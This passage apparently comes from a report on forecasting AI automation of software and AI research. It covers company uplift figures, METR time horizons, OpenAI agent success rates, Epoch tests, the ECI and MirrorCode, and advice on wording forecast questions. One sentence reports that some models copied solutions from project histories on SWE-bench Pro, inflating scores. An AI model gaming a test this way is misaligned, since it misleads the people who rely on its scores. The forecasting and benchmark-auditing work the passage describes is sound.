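An overall pace of 1.7 requires much more than an uplift of 1.7 for employees, because research also depends on things that faster staff cannot speed up, such as computing power. In August, the chance of reaching that pace by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's.

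The new forecasts are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the other forecasters had expected it later. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

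| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's model, keeping only runs with a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's own automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

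The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same company's data and two of the estimates use staff reports. The predicted date in the first row also depends on the historical pace the model must match. It moved later when the forecasters also required the model to match an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026.

The whole update depends on METR's central figure. At 1.3, the low end of what METR considered unsurprising, the same calculation gives an AI-driven pace of 1.23. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a forecaster who used METR's low figure instead of its central one would have had little reason to change his mind.

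### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI released two reports titled *Research acceleration*, in September and November 2026, on tasks that its research staff had handed to coding agents. These internal data are closer to ordinary work than an index of test scores is.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded in staff sessions and to group tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. The company left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to step in. Among successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

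The November report counts tasks that agents completed without one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which METR's formula can convert into rough time horizons. The last two rows are calculated as if every task in a range had the same length, 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer one. These are the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale.

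| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The odds of success improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% ones because they are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

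Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If staff who split their requests equally between the two learned to make four-fifths of them monitoring tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% with no change in the model.

### The dispute over benchmark and workplace horizons

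Naam used the OpenAI data, and similar figures from Google, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. Comparing the same models in both settings, he found that benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times the companies' internal ones. He also compared the internal figures with the estimated 80% horizon of the best model available on 1 September, which was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

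Part of the 33-fold gap comes from differences in whose working time is counted. METR's human times mostly come from people new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows it. If so, and if newcomers are 5 to 18 times slower, as METR's contractors were, this difference alone could reduce the gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR's tasks come with full instructions, whereas a researcher's first request often leaves something out. When the researcher adds it later, the task no longer counts as unaided under OpenAI's November measure, even if the agent made no mistake.

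Critics also told Naam that some requests inside a company are impossible. This matters most at high success rates. If 15% of requests are impossible whatever their length, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve used earlier to explain METR's method, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its value, but the 50% horizon only to about two-thirds. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the gap look larger than a comparison at 50% would. If recent models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks, that is about 18 times the rough OpenAI figure for October, compared with about 30 times at 80%.

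Another objection was that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That fits poorly with public results, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra together lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam could not test the objection directly because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

OpenAI reported in September that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level work, which may explain the slow growth. Tasks of the same length may have become harder, which would hide some of the models' improvement. If staff have also learned which requests agents handle well, the results could instead overstate the improvement. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

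METR found that its more expensive tasks give results closer to OpenAI's. This supports Naam's main point that the easily scored tasks behind the famous chart overstate the models' abilities. It also suggests that better tests can close part of the gap with OpenAI's results.

Naam also claims that real-world progress is much slower than the charts suggest. This claim is weaker because it depends on the 80% horizon over four months, and because OpenAI's success rates on tasks of several hours rose quickly.

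### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which does not sell models, has tested them on its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job. AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to regular tasks across Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to people.

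In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points on the grading rubric. In November Hong reported that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Reports can average 82% on a rubric and still all fail to meet the employee standard, because a report can satisfy most of the rubric and contain a mistake that makes it unusable. The two measures would give forecasters very different impressions of how close AI is to doing the job. Epoch's tasks cover research and communication more than software engineering, so they are better evidence about automating a small research group than about an Automated Coder.

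### How these measures work as forecast targets

Records of real work measure the automation of engineering more directly than any earlier indicator, because forecasters don't have to infer it from test scores. If agents inside an AI company complete most day-long tasks without help, that company has already automated a good part of its engineering.

AI companies usually judge their own results on these measures. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. These statements can both be true, since an intern works under direction, but a forecasting question on whether OpenAI would reach the goal would have resolved according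 to OpenAI's own interpretation of it. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's risk thresholds raise the same difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A forecasting question that depends on Anthropic declaring the threshold crossed could therefore resolve No even if an informed outsider thinks it has been crossed.

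The figures also change with each publication. Anthropic put its acceleration at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. Six weeks later METR's report contained 1.9, 1.4 and "around twice", each defensible for a different choice of models and evidence. In September OpenAI highlighted how often people had to step in, while the numbers reported from November cover only unaided successes. Neither company has committed to a fixed series that forecasters could use to compare one year with the next.

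Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements either. Anyone with a budget can rerun SWE-bench Verified to check a score, and auditors have found faults in the benchmark's tests. But checking OpenAI's success rates would require access to its staff's private sessions and its classifier. Even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic's revenue will be the easiest of these internal figures to verify. Newsroom America reports that the company recently sold shares to the public, and a listed company has to publish audited accounts on a schedule. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power the company can devote to customers.

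## How to choose and word a coding forecast question

Company records are not the only indicator with a serious weakness. Every one available at the end of 2026 has some drawback, so a question writer has to decide what the forecast is for before choosing one. A workable procedure has eight steps:

1. Name the outcome that the forecast should inform.
2. List the indicators that might track it.
3. Estimate each indicator's headroom on the closing date.
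4. Check who will publish the number, and whether they have a reason to continue.
5. Check how secret the tasks are and how good the grading is.
6. Fix which systems, attempts and budgets count.
7. Write a successor clause for a changed or withdrawn test, and a fallback in case no number appears.
8. Add a second indicator that would fail for different reasons.

Most candidates drop out by the fifth step. The wording comes late because careful wording can't rescue a question about a saturated test.

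### From an outcome to a shortlist

Whether software firms will hand their routine maintenance to AI by 2030, for example, is too vague and too distant to resolve directly, but it depends on narrower conditions. The AI has to finish such jobs reliably, maintainers have to accept its code, and the work has to cost less than an employee's time. A question about reliability could use METR's 80% time horizon rather than the 50% one. A question about acceptance could use a review like the one METR's maintainers gave to SWE-bench patches, and a question about cost could use a measure with a spending limit.

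This list omits the Remote Labor Index (RLI) because few of its projects involve coding. RLI would rank near the top if the forecast were about freelance work in general.

A benchmark's implied comparison with people can mislead because, as Hong and colleagues explain, designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, not to match a human job. A score of 90% can therefore show that a model is far ahead of last year's without showing whether a firm could use it.

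### How much headroom will be left

In AI Digest's 2025 survey, some respondents forecast a RE-Bench score that no system could reach. Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum at 1.82, the average of the seven tasks' individual limits, which range from 1.25 to 2.53. Epoch AI inferred from the respondents' explanations that they had not considered the maximum. A question writer can prevent this by stating the maximum next to the current score.

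The next step is to project the score to the closing date. A straight line through percentages eventually passes 100%, so it is better to work in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. The best RLI score rose from 2.5% in late October 2025 to 41.3% about 12.5 months later. In log-odds, those scores are

ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66 and ln(0.413/0.587) = −0.35

The gain is 3.31, or 3.18 a year. Another year at the same pace would bring the log-odds to 2.83, which is a score of

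1/(1 + e^−2.83) = 94%

After two years, the score would be above 99%. A question closing in 2029 would probably measure only disputes over the last few projects.

This estimate is very crude. It comes from a line through two points, and the lower point is based on six successful projects. Testers also gave the later models more money and better tools, so part of the rise may not recur. The calculation assumes that an AI could eventually succeed on every project. If evaluators would never accept AI work on 10% of them, the same method gives 86% after a year instead of 94%.

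SWE-bench Verified shows how far off the method can be. Between August and December 2024 the best score from a released model rose from 33.2% to about 62%, a gain of 1.19 in log-odds in four months. That pace would have taken it to 98% by the end of 2025, and counting the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for its unreleased o3 would make the projection even higher. The actual score was 80.9%, so the log-odds grew at about a quarter of the projected rate. It is worth trying slower rates on the RLI too:

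| Pace compared with the past year | Best RLI score, end of 2027 | Best RLI score, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Half | 81% | 99% |
| A quarter | 64% | 90% |

A question closing at the end of 2027 still looks worthwhile, because reasonable forecasters could expect a score anywhere from the sixties to the nineties. By the end of 2029, even the slowest of these rates would push the score so high that faulty projects and strict evaluators could account for most of the missing points.

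### Who will publish, and how good the test is

A laboratory can stop reporting a benchmark at any time, and an independent group can run out of money or patience. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee calculates. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* expected tasks to become exponentially harder to make and time while the results became less valid, until time horizons in their original form were no longer worth maintaining. METR published a suite with 200-hour tasks in November 2026, but the suite relies mostly on estimated human times. A question writer should therefore allow for the possibility that a publisher will keep a measure's name but change how it produces the number.

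It also helps to look at how a benchmark's publisher handles reports of errors. A participant in the discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting the problem to the project. Other testers may also stop using a benchmark. By the time OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

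For the tasks and the grading, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes requiring an audit trail for every leaderboard. The trail should include the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaned-up subset. The second score is especially useful to a question writer because, if both scores would give the same answer, a later dispute about faulty tasks will not matter much.

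Few question writers have time to audit a benchmark themselves, but Epoch AI began publishing benchmark reviews in the autumn of 2026 (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In one batch of eight, it rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The batch is small, but it suggests that a benchmark shouldn't be trusted just because it is in use.

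### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any one test by merging the results of many. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks, and the method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Like Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of time horizons, it uses item-response theory. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. No model has to take every benchmark. If one model takes both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is, so we can compare models that have taken only one of them.

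Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch may revisit those anchors. It treats the scale as linear, so a ten-point difference is equally impressive anywhere on it, but this holds only as far as the same S-shaped curve fits every benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

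The ECI has no fixed ceiling, as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks. Its drawback for forecasters is that a model's score can change after release. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October their scores were 169 and 166, probably because Epoch AI had added more results. The answer to a question on whether any model would reach 168 could have changed without a new model. Epoch AI then switched to a Bayesian method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, though even one point can move a score across a threshold.

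Asking for a ratio of score gaps solves part of this problem. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the ratio is 1.2. If Epoch AI moved the zero point or stretched the scale, all the scores would change but the ratio would not. The ratio would still shift if new results changed the estimate for one of the three models.

A question about which model leads needs a rule for ties. In late October, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with 169 points. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method gives Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable model, and that estimate could serve as a tie-breaker. For a coding outcome, the writer should name Epoch AI's separate software-engineering index, where Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 when Astra led on the general index.

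### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether an AI can rebuild an entire program without seeing its code. The AI can run the original program, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. Its replacement must behave the same way as the original. The 25 programs include bioinformatics tools, cryptography software and interpreters, which run code written in a particular language. Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR, which also supported it with a grant.

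Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the replacement must give exactly the same output as the original on all of them. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an AI cannot pass by storing the expected answers. Epoch AI also keeps the agent off the internet and scores its code on a separate system that doesn't have the original program.

One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, but the best AI versions failed one of the 2,001 tests because of an obscure command for editing dates, so none counts as a full solution.

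A question writer should check MirrorCode's current top score on the leaderboard before choosing a closing date, because several stronger models have appeared since it launched in mid-2026. Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. That spring, before the full release, a METR employee said MirrorCode had become partly saturated while it was still being developed.

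The writer also has to name the version of MirrorCode, because a question about "the best MirrorCode score" could have two answers. The leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and uses 15 others, each in two programming languages. It allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original paper covered all 25 programs, gave most attempts only 1 billion tokens and set no time limit. One run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, which would exceed the leaderboard's time limit.

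Three of the programs are private, but the others are open source, and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did seem to remember, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results. However, companies can also train models on tasks of the same kind. Meta released a similar benchmark, ProgramBench, with 200 programs in May 2026. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* recommends such tasks for reinforcement learning because their many automatic checks give frequent feedback, and *ProgramGym* (2026) is about producing training environments for them at scale. MirrorCode scores may soon rise faster than skill at less well-specified work, such as software maintenance at a firm, where teams seldom have a specification as complete as an existing program.

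### The choices in December 2026

The table compares the main indicators. The dates for METR's horizons assume a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an 80% horizon of about eight hours, and reliable measurement up to about 100 hours.

| Indicator | Headroom | Publisher | Resistance to training on the test | Closeness to real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | Probably none: best score 80.3%, estimated ceiling about 77% | Scale AI, but OpenAI has withdrawn its support | Low: tasks and solutions are public | Medium: real code changes, no review |
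| METR time horizons | 50% horizon until about April 2027, 80% horizon until about the end of 2027 | METR, for the models it chooses to test | Medium: many private tasks, but of a known kind | Medium: long tasks, mostly self-contained |
| Remote Labor Index | Good for 2027, poor for 2029 | CAIS and Scale AI | High: all but ten of 240 projects are private | High for freelance projects, but little coding |
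| Productivity trials | No fixed ceiling, but few people will work without AI | METR, with no fixed schedule | High: developers bring their own tasks | High |
| Company data | None fixed for uplift; success rates stop at 100% | The companies, when they choose | High, but staff can change what they delegate | Highest |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No fixed ceiling while Epoch AI adds harder tests | Epoch AI, regularly | Mixed: depends on its 41 benchmarks | Low |
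| MirrorCode | Uncertain: 56% at launch in mid-2026 | Epoch AI | Medium: three private programs of 25 | Medium: whole programs, but complete specifications |

METR's 80% horizon is the best compromise for a question about the maintenance outcome that closes in 2027. Company data are closer to real work, but a company can change its definition between reports. SWE-bench Pro is the test here that most resembles maintenance, and a writer might reasonably prefer its repaired second version once that version has a longer record.

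The ECI and METR's horizon can look like independent indicators, but they seem to follow much the same progress on work that is easy to grade. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 19-point lead over GPT-5 would equal 3.8 doublings, raising the horizon from GPT-5's 3.5 hours to about 49 hours. That is close to the 40 or so hours that Faisal's account implies. If both indicators diverge from progress on maintenance work, they will probably do so together.

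A better measure to pair with METR's horizon is the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help, which was 35% in October 2026. It could fail if OpenAI stops publishing it or if staff delegate different work, but neither would affect METR's suite. If METR's horizon quadrupled while OpenAI's success rate stayed near 35%, that would be a sign of drift, and a forecaster should become less confident that longer horizons mean more automated maintenance.

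### A complete question

The following question puts the procedure into practice:

> What will be the longest 80% time horizon that METR has reported by 30 September 2027 for any AI model released to the public by 30 June 2027? The possible answers are under 12 hours, 12–24 hours, 24–48 hours, 48–96 hours, and 96 hours or more.

It comes with these rules:

1. The figure is METR's central estimate on the suite it published on 20 November 2026, as METR's website shows it on 30 September 2027. Later corrections do not count. A value exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher range.
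2. Only METR's own measurements count, in its standard scaffold and with its usual limits on spending. A best-of-several-attempts result does not count. If METR gives several estimates for a model and names none as the main one, use their geometric mean.
3. If METR gives only a lower limit, treat that limit as the estimate.
4. If METR replaces the suite, use the new one provided that METR has measured at least two models on both. For the two strongest of these, divide the new 80% horizon by the old one. The geometric mean of the two ratios must lie between 2/3 and 3/2. If it does not, only results on the old suite count.
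5. If METR has published no eligible estimate for a model released in 2027, annul the question.
6. A named person makes the final decision and publishes the reasons.

The question should also state the best 80% horizon on its opening date, measured under the same rules. AI Digest's 2025 survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion for AI companies' combined annualised revenue, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the correct one. The actual result was $30.4 billion, so the correct starting figure would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

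The answer ranges come from the headroom estimate. The period from 20 November 2026 to 30 June 2027 is 7.3 months, or two doublings at METR's central rate, which would take the horizon from eight hours to about 33. The longest and shortest doubling times in METR's interval would take it to 23 and 90 hours. Each range covers one doubling, so the plausible results fall in three different ranges, with one more range below and one above.

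The AI Digest rules that Manifold copied let organisers decide whether to include models evaluated after the deadline, and whether to adjust or disqualify scores that contamination has substantially raised. The model question instead sets a fixed period of three months for late results. It accepts only METR's own corrections, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate how many points or hours to remove for contamination.

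### Three awkward events

Suppose METR replaces its old suite with a new one in April 2027 and measures two models on both. One model scores 10 hours on the old suite and 14 on the new one, and the other scores 18 and 24. The ratios are 1.40 and 1.33, with a geometric mean of 1.37, so the new suite qualifies. In June a stronger model reaches 52 hours on the new suite, and the question resolves to the 48–96 hour range. The same model might have reached only about 38 hours on the old suite, which would have put it one range lower.

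A limit narrower than 3/2 would prevent some of these shifts but reject more successors. METR's change to version 1.1 is a useful test of the rule, although the available figures are for 50% horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, so the geometric mean of the ratios of new to old horizons was 1.31 and the suite would have qualified. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, so a rule based on those models would have rejected it. The strongest models are the right ones to compare because the answer will depend on one of them.

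Suppose a laboratory releases a model in June and reports an 80% horizon of 110 hours. The laboratory made 50 attempts at each task and used a trained model to choose among them. Under the second rule, the report does not count, and METR has until the end of September to test the model itself. If METR finds a horizon of 40 hours, the answer is 24–48 hours. If METR never tests it, the question resolves on the next-best model, and the answer may be too low.

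That drawback is acceptable for this outcome, since a firm deciding whether to hand over maintenance will rarely pay for 50 attempts at every bug. The rule also excludes results that nobody can interpret. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, describes a week in September when the published scores alone would have put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at agentic coding, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. The companies disclosed very little about the scaffolds, tools and sampling behind those scores. For a question about the most dangerous thing any laboratory could do, the writer should reverse the rule and accept the 110 hours.

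In the last case, METR publishes nothing about models from 2027, and the organisers annul the question. Annulment seems neutral but can bias the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster sees an even chance that the best horizon will be 48 hours or more. If it is, she thinks there is a 40% chance that METR will fail to publish, because its tasks have become too easy. If it isn't, she puts that chance at 10%. Among the cases that resolve, the share at 48 hours or more is

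(0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

Her best answer to the question is therefore 40%, although she believes the true chance is 50%. A companion question on whether METR will publish makes this bias visible. Her forecast on that question would be 75%. A reader who saw both forecasts could work out that the unconditional chance lies between 30%, if every unpublished result is below 48 hours, and 55%, if every one is above. The third rule also helps, because a report of "at least 50 hours" settles the question instead of voiding it.

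### Choosing between the alternatives

A fixed test works well for a question that closes within about a year, or when the test's tasks and grading software are public. Everyone forecasts the same quantity throughout, and an outsider can still produce the result if the publisher loses interest. Over several years, saturation is a greater risk than a bad successor. A writer who needs a long-running coding question should probably use the software-engineering version of the ECI and accept that its contents will change.

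Numeric ranges are usually better than a single threshold. On a test with few long tasks, chance can easily push a score past a threshold. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. With a threshold of 12 hours, that one task would have decided the question. With ranges, one task could still change the answer, but forecasters could spread their probability over neighbouring ranges. A threshold makes sense when a real decision depends on it, for example if a company has promised new safeguards once its models pass a stated score.

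No published figure exists for some outcomes, such as whether an AI's code is good enough for a firm to rely on. A panel of engineers could judge this, but forecasters would then have to predict the panel's standards as well as the AI's ability. Reviewers can be strict, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human solutions that their projects had already merged. A panel should therefore judge human work alongside the AI's without knowing which is which, and the forecast question should be how the two acceptance rates compare.

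Resolving a question from published figures still sometimes requires judgement. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. A prediction market could have paid out before the change. The model question assigns such decisions to one person because a panel would be slow and the rules leave little to decide. For a question with large prizes, two or three people with no stake in the answer would be safer.

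If no figure appears, the organisers can annul the question or use a default answer. The last published value is the worst default for a fast-moving measure, because it treats missing data as if there had been no progress. A default of No is acceptable when publication is part of the outcome. For example, "Will METR report a horizon of 100 hours?" should resolve No if METR reports nothing, but only because the title says "report" rather than "reach".

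Organisers can also pay for a final run, which is easiest with a test that others can repeat. MirrorCode's leaderboard uses 15 programs, of which two are private. An outsider could run the other 13 in two languages with three attempts each, for a total of 78 runs. These would cost about $20,000 at $251 each, the cost of Opus 4.7 on gotree, or about $203,000 at $2,600 each, the cost of the most expensive run. The true cost depends on the model, and most runs should be far cheaper than the longest one.

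Paying for a run reduces the chance of annulment and lets the organisers test the model forecasters care about most. Before the question opens, the organisers should set the money aside and state how they will choose the model. They should run the test soon after the closing date, since the company may later change the model or withdraw it from sale.
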